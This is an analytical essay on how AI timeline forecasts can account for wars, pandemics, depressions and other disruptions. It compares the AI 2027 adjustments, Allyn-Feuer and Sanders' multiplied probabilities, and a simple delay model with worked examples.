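No well-known AI forecast seems to have failed mainly because of a war, pandemic or disaster. But that is weak evidence that such shocks won't derail a forecast for 2042 or later, because many of the famous predictions covered ten years or less, and most date from before AI depended on scarce chips from Taiwan.

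Shocks explain the recent errors even less. Since 2022, forecasters who were wrong about AI's abilities have mostly expected them too late. If the pandemic or the war in Iran had slowed AI more, many of those forecasts would have been more accurate.

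## Ways to put disruption into an AI forecast

A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories could make a long-range AI forecast wrong. A forecaster can allow for such shocks in three ways: leave them out of the model and adjust its result by judgement, multiply the chances of avoiding each one, or estimate how many years they would add to the timeline. The third is the most useful because it shows why the same war matters more to a forecast for 2046 than to one for 2028.

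### Leaving shocks out and adjusting afterwards

Lifland and Jurkovic left shocks out of the AI 2027 model, which forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder. They assumed no large-scale catastrophe (such as a solar flare, a pandemic or a nuclear war), no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies, and no significant disruption of supply chains. They did include one foreseeable slowdown, halving the growth in computing from 2029 because companies might no longer be able to raise their spending so fast.

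Each forecaster then gave an all-things-considered date, which also accounted for outside influences such as geopolitics and the economy. The table compares these dates with those from the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which adds up the time AI needs to close each remaining gap. The last row combines the views of three professional forecasters from the group FutureSearch. Brackets show 80% ranges.

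| Forecaster | Model's median | All-things-considered median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The medians moved one or two years later, but shocks can't explain all of the changes. The late end of Jurkovic's range moved earlier, from 2044 to 2040, and accounting for possible wars and pandemics wouldn't make a forecast earlier. He probably also gave weight to the time-horizon method, for which his range ended in 2033.

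FutureSearch's exact dates were January 2032 and November 2033. Schwarz, one of its forecasters, gives three main reasons for the later date. First, governments might intervene, or a geopolitical crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might break out. Second, AI companies might suffer setbacks, for instance if OpenAI lost a lawsuit over its restructuring. Third, they might not make superhuman coders their top priority. Only the geopolitical crisis is a shock from outside AI development, and Schwarz doesn't say how many months that risk added to the forecast.

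Lifland's adjustment had even less to do with shocks. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the group's next model, he explained that he had moved his AI 2027 date later because of "unknown unknowns". He then added about a year and a half to the new model's median, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and AI companies might run short of training data. Kokotajlo kept the new model's median and widened his range in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

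Kokotajlo's choice now looks like the better one. At the end of 2025, Lifland thought his first adjustment had been right, because 2030 looked more plausible than the model's December 2028. Less than a year later, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. If that forecast is right, the adjustment moved a reasonable date in the wrong direction. Unknown influences can speed AI up as well as slow it down, so they justify a wider range more than a later median.

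Adjusting a forecast by judgement can also leave readers unsure which slowdowns a date allows for. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't been clear about this. Their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but they had given the matter little thought, and some had assumed the opposite. They decided to assume in all future forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

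The November forecast has a narrower condition, that there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". An earthquake that stopped chip production would therefore void a forecast under the August rule but not the November forecast.

Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, adjusted probabilities rather than dates, which made his allowance easier to see. He reduced the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%. His reasons were also mostly technical, but a forecaster could show an allowance for war in the same way.

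Leaving out shocks also makes a written scenario too smooth. In the podcast interview *50* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. An author who always writes down the most likely outcome will leave the event out every month, but at that rate there is a 60% chance of at least one over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more such events, although critics could then have attacked each one as improbable.

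### Multiplying the chances of avoiding each shock

The best-known forecast that explicitly includes shocks is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than human labor costs and that companies have deployed on a large scale. They list ten conditions, estimate the chance of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply these chances together. They also give figures for 2100.

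| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | no longer a constraint |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
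| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| All conditions hold | 0.4% | 41% |

Wars, pandemics and depressions are a small part of why the forecast is as low as 0.4%. Together they multiply the probability from the other seven conditions by 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.60. That probability is only 0.67%, so removing all three shocks raises the result from 0.4% to about 0.7%. The first five conditions, which concern technology and manufacturing, already reduce the probability to 1.1%, so someone who thinks the forecast is far too low has to dispute those.

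The figure for war combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of such a delay, and so a 70% chance of avoiding it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a war over Taiwan was the most likely cause. They pointed out that even a bloodless invasion could stop TSMC's factories, which depend on foreign materials, spare parts and engineering support.

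Some of the evidence for the 40% is weak. The forecasts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected implied a 36–71% chance of a conflict over Taiwan within 15 years. The 71% comes from treating the share of experts who predicted a conflict in the next year, about 8%, as a yearly probability. Like the LEAP panel's vote shares, that figure isn't a probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose an estimate near the bottom of the range, so the mistake probably had little effect on it.

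They put the chance of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza at 18% over 20 years. They gave a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would delay AGI past the deadline, which implies that only about a quarter of pandemics that severe would do so. They added another 5% for engineered pandemics. They counted one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years of American history, which gives roughly a 10% chance in 20 years, and assumed that half of such depressions would delay AGI long enough to miss the deadline. As evidence that the Great Depression slowed technology, they note that American patent applications fell by over 40% and didn't recover until the 1960s. But productivity grew strongly in the 1930s, so the fall in patent applications may overstate the damage.

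Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept the objection that a war may delay AGI without preventing it. But they believed that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the last five years, when a delay of a few years would be enough to miss the deadline. They advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to use substantially lower estimates for the three risks. In their own forecast, these risks remove 40% of the remaining probability of AGI by 2043 but only 16% by 2100. The longer period will contain more wars and pandemics, but AI would usually have time to recover from them.

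Critics also questioned the order of the conditions, because if the first five have all come true, AGI already exists and a war can no longer derail it. The two forecasters replied that the first five describe what would happen without a derailment, and the others give the chance of a derailment in a world otherwise on course. That makes the multiplication valid, but a world on course for AGI would have greatly expanded its chip production, probably in many countries, so it should depend less on Taiwan than the world does now. The forecasters conceded that they might have based the war figure too much on today's factories.

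The shocks may also not be independent, since a war can cause a depression. For factors that rise and fall together, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest keeping only the lowest probability and setting the rest to 100%. The chance of avoiding all three shocks is 60% if they are independent, 70% if every derailing pandemic or depression comes with a derailing war, and 55% if no two ever happen together. With the other conditions unchanged, the final result stays between 0.37% and 0.47%, so dependence among the shocks hardly matters here. Dependence among the technical conditions could matter far more, because a breakthrough in algorithms might also make AI cheaper and improve robots.

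The most damaging criticism is that the product includes events that could knock AGI off course but none that could put it back. One critic imagined three such helpful events: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of bringing AGI by 2043, the total would rise from 0.4% to over 14%. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%. Helpful events have a large effect because they can add probability from the 99% of futures that were off course, while setbacks can only reduce the 1% that were on course. The forecasters called it very reasonable to include helpful events. Still, 5% each is generous if most of the off-course futures would otherwise miss the deadline by decades.

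### Treating shocks as delays

A forecaster who wants a date rather than a probability for one deadline can treat shocks as lost time. Suppose AI needs *W* more years of undisturbed work to reach a milestone. During those years, shocks arrive at an average rate of *r* a year, and each one pauses progress for *d* years. The expected number of shocks is *r* × *W*, so the mean delay is

*r* × *W* × *d*

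If shocks can happen at any moment, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*rW*), which gives almost the same result as the formula for yearly chances. The table uses a rate of 4% a year and a pause of three years.

| | *W* = 2 years | *W* = 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no shock | 92% | 45% |
| Chance of exactly one | 7% | 36% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.3% | 19% |
| Mean delay | 0.24 years | 2.4 years |

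With two years to go, the chance of at least one shock is 8%, and with 20 years to go it is 55%. The mean delay grows in proportion to the time AI still needs. For the two-year forecast, the mean delay of 0.24 years (about three months) is misleading, because in this model the milestone arrives either on time or at least three years late. A forecaster could better describe this as "2028, with an 8% chance that a shock makes it 2031 or later".

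Judging by the past, a rate of 4% is probably too high. It implies a three-year standstill every 25 years on average, but no shock since 1945 has visibly stopped progress in computing for that long. If the rate were 4% a year, the chance of going this long without such a standstill would be only 4%. Adding two imaginary years to the record, as in the estimate for an invasion of Taiwan, gives a rate of about 1.2% and reduces the mean delays to 0.07 and 0.7 years. But the historical rate may be too low now that AI depends so heavily on Taiwan.

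The formula includes only shocks that strike while AI is progressing. If new shocks can also strike during a pause, and each adds three years, the mean delay becomes *W* × *rd*/(1 − *rd*). For 20 years of work, that raises the mean delay from 2.4 years to 2.7. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the rate of shocks.

As a rough check, the delay model suggests that shocks account for less than half of either AI 2027 adjustment, even with a pessimistic 4% yearly chance of a three-year delay. In April 2025, Lifland's model put the superhuman coder about 3.7 years away. Shocks would add a little over five months to that on average, but he added at least a year to his median. FutureSearch's model put the same milestone almost seven years away, so shocks would account for about ten of the 22 months FutureSearch added.

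### Why a missed deadline depends on the time to spare

The delay model also shows when it is reasonable to multiply by a chance of avoiding disruption. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders faced a 20-year deadline in 2023. If undisturbed AGI would arrive at a random time in the last five years of such a period, the same rate and pause give a 63% chance of still meeting the deadline. Their three factors for shocks multiply to 60%, which is about what this model gives.

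Now suppose that, without disruption, AGI would arrive after ten years. It would take four shocks to delay it past the deadline, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. Wars and pandemics are as likely as before, but there is time to recover from them. So the probability of avoiding derailment in one forecast can't be reused in another with a different expected date.

### Uncertainty about the undisturbed date

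Forecasters disagree about *W* by much more than these shocks would add. For the automated coder, the August 2026 forecasts in Lifland and colleagues had these 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

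The medians alone of the three forecasts differ by more than two years, although all three use the same model and assume that nothing interrupts development. In April 2026, Kokotajlo revised his forecast by about a year and a half, according to the AI Futures Project. That revision was about six times the mean delay from shocks in a two-year forecast.

Shocks add more years to a long forecast, but the uncertainty about *W* is also larger in a long forecast. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of *W* is a bell curve centred on 20 years, with a standard deviation of ten. Shocks at the same rate raise the average from 20 to 22.4 years and the standard deviation from 10 to about 11.5, so most of the range still comes from not knowing how hard AGI is.

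Shocks still matter to a forecaster. Evidence about AI can narrow the uncertainty about *W*, as METR's report on Anthropic did, but it can't reduce the chance of an earthquake. If researchers agreed that AGI needed about 20 more years, shocks would become one of the main reasons the date was still uncertain.

### Partial slowdowns, collapse and lucky shocks

Few shocks would stop AI research completely. If a shock slows progress by a share *s* for *L* years, the lost time is *s* × *L*, which the forecaster can use as *d*. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from more computing and half from better algorithms. On that assumption, a war that stopped all growth in computing for four years would delay AI progress by two years if work on algorithms continued at full speed. The actual delay would be longer, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.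 The AI Futures Project left this effect out of its first model, and including it moved the forecast for the superhuman coder about a year later.

The damage would also take time to appear. In a review published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Max Harms expected trouble around Taiwan to have slowed AI by September 2027. He became less confident after Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that a break in chip production slows AI only after a lag, because companies keep the chips they already have. If the lag is one year, only shocks in the first *W* − 1 years can delay the milestone. This lag halves the mean delay for a two-year forecast, from 0.24 to 0.12 years, but reduces the mean delay for a 20-year forecast only from 2.4 to 2.3 years.

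If there is any chance that a collapse is permanent, the mean delay is infinite, so the forecaster has to give the chance of "never" separately and use a median for the date. As a rough guide, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures for 2100 imply a 16% chance that a war, pandemic or depression prevents AGI this century, or about 0.2% a year. At that rate, the chance of a permanent stop is 0.4% for a milestone that needs two years and 4% for one that needs 20. Both may be too high, since some of the 16% could be long delays that end after 2100.

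Some shocks could bring the milestone forward. The Second World War probably sped up computing, and a government that feared losing a war might spend heavily on AI. If such events happen at a rate *a* and each saves *g* years, the mean delay becomes *W* × (*rd* − *ag*). If one happens every 50 years and saves a year, the mean delay in the 20-year forecast falls from 2.4 to 2.0 years. A single war could also have both effects, slowing progress by cutting off chips and speeding it up by increasing research budgets.

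Lucky shocks can't fully offset the delays from other shocks, because they can save at most the time that remains. If a milestone is two years away, a breakthrough can bring it forward by less than two years, while a war can delay it by ten. Harms uses this asymmetry to explain why the most likely year for transformative AI can be 2027 while the median is 2030 or 2031. He expected readers to look back on AI 2027 and judge it too fast because an unlikely event that the scenario left out had happened.

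### When AI progress raises the risk of war

All these calculations assume that shocks are unrelated to AI, but a country that sees a rival close to AGI may have a reason to attack. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that if an American company were about to replace most human labour, the Russian government might see that it could lose its export markets and military standing, with little time to react. This was one of their main reasons for raising their estimate of the chance of severe war to 40%. They also thought AI would make engineered pandemics more likely, although it could help people respond to natural ones.

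The AI 2027 scenario contains a milder version of the same effect. China steals the leading American company's model in early 2027, when AI is close to automating coding, and the theft intensifies the race between the two countries.

If the risk of disruption rises mainly shortly before AGI, short forecasts are more vulnerable to it than the simple model suggests. Suppose the risk of a three-year shock is 4% a year, as before, plus 5% a year during the final two years.

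| | *W* = 2 years | *W* = 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shock at a constant 4% | 8% | 55% |
| Chance with the extra risk | 16% | 59% |
| Mean delay at a constant 4% | 0.24 years | 2.4 years |
| Mean delay with the extra risk | 0.54 years | 2.7 years |

The extra risk adds about 0.3 years to both forecasts, because every path to AGI includes those last two years. This is small for the 20-year forecast but more than doubles the mean delay for the two-year forecast. The 5% is invented, and no past case could supply a better figure, because no country has ever been two years from AGI. A chip shortage would also take time to have an effect, which would weaken the result unless the attacker struck data centres or laboratories directly.

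This link between AI and war also makes "if there is no war" harder to interpret. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come quickly or slowly, and that the quick path leads to war 40% of the time and the slow path 10% of the time. Out of 100 futures, 30 are quick and peaceful and 45 are slow and peaceful. The quick path therefore makes up 40% of the peaceful futures, compared with 50% of all futures if nobody could interfere. The AI Futures Project's August condition, that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, describes the case without interference. A forecaster who looks only at peaceful futures is answering a different question and will tend to give a later date.

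### Publishing both dates

A forecaster can avoid much of this confusion by publishing two dates, one that assumes no major disruption and an unconditional one that includes the risk. They suit different decisions. A government deciding whether to slow AI needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. It can't learn that from an unconditional date, which already includes a guess about what the government will do. Lifland and colleagues forecast only the undisturbed case for a similar reason. They find it more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is. A student choosing a profession has no influence over governments or wars, so the unconditional date is more useful.

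Some people have to prepare for both early and late arrival. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't come in 2027, or if it would fail if the crucial events took longer. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and notes that the dates would move later if companies or governments decided to limit progress.

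Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one also requires estimating the chance of a disruption and the chance of meeting the date despite one. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within two years if nothing interferes. If the chance of a disruption is 8%, the overall chance is at least 0.92 × 50%, or 46%, even if any disruption would rule the milestone out. In the bell-curve example, the chance of arrival within 20 years falls from 50% to about 42%.

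The same method applies to the AI Impacts surveys. If the December 2024 survey kept the assumption that science continues without major disruption, its median of 2042 is a conditional date. That date is 16 years away, so three-year shocks at a rate of 4% a year would add about two years and move the unconditional date to around 2044. At the historical rate of 1.2% a year, they would add about seven months.

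Giving one date that assumes no disruption and an unconditional date that allows for it also shows why forecasters disagree. One person may expect AGI in 2031 if nothing interferes but add four years for political and military trouble, while another expects no major disruption and AGI in 2035. Both have an unconditional date of 2035. If China and the United States then reached a lasting settlement over Taiwan, the first person should move that date earlier and the second should hardly change it.

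A conditional date is only useful if readers can tell whether the condition held. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed "no significant supply chain disruptions" in their 2025 forecast but didn't define "significant". The Iran war of 2026 disrupted oil and helium supplies but not TSMC's growth, so a critic could score the forecast while a defender called it void. A forecaster could prevent this dispute by naming a measure in advance, such as worldwide shipments of advanced AI chips falling by half for two quarters in a row. By that test, a war like the one in Iran would not void the forecast, but a long blockade of Taiwan probably would.
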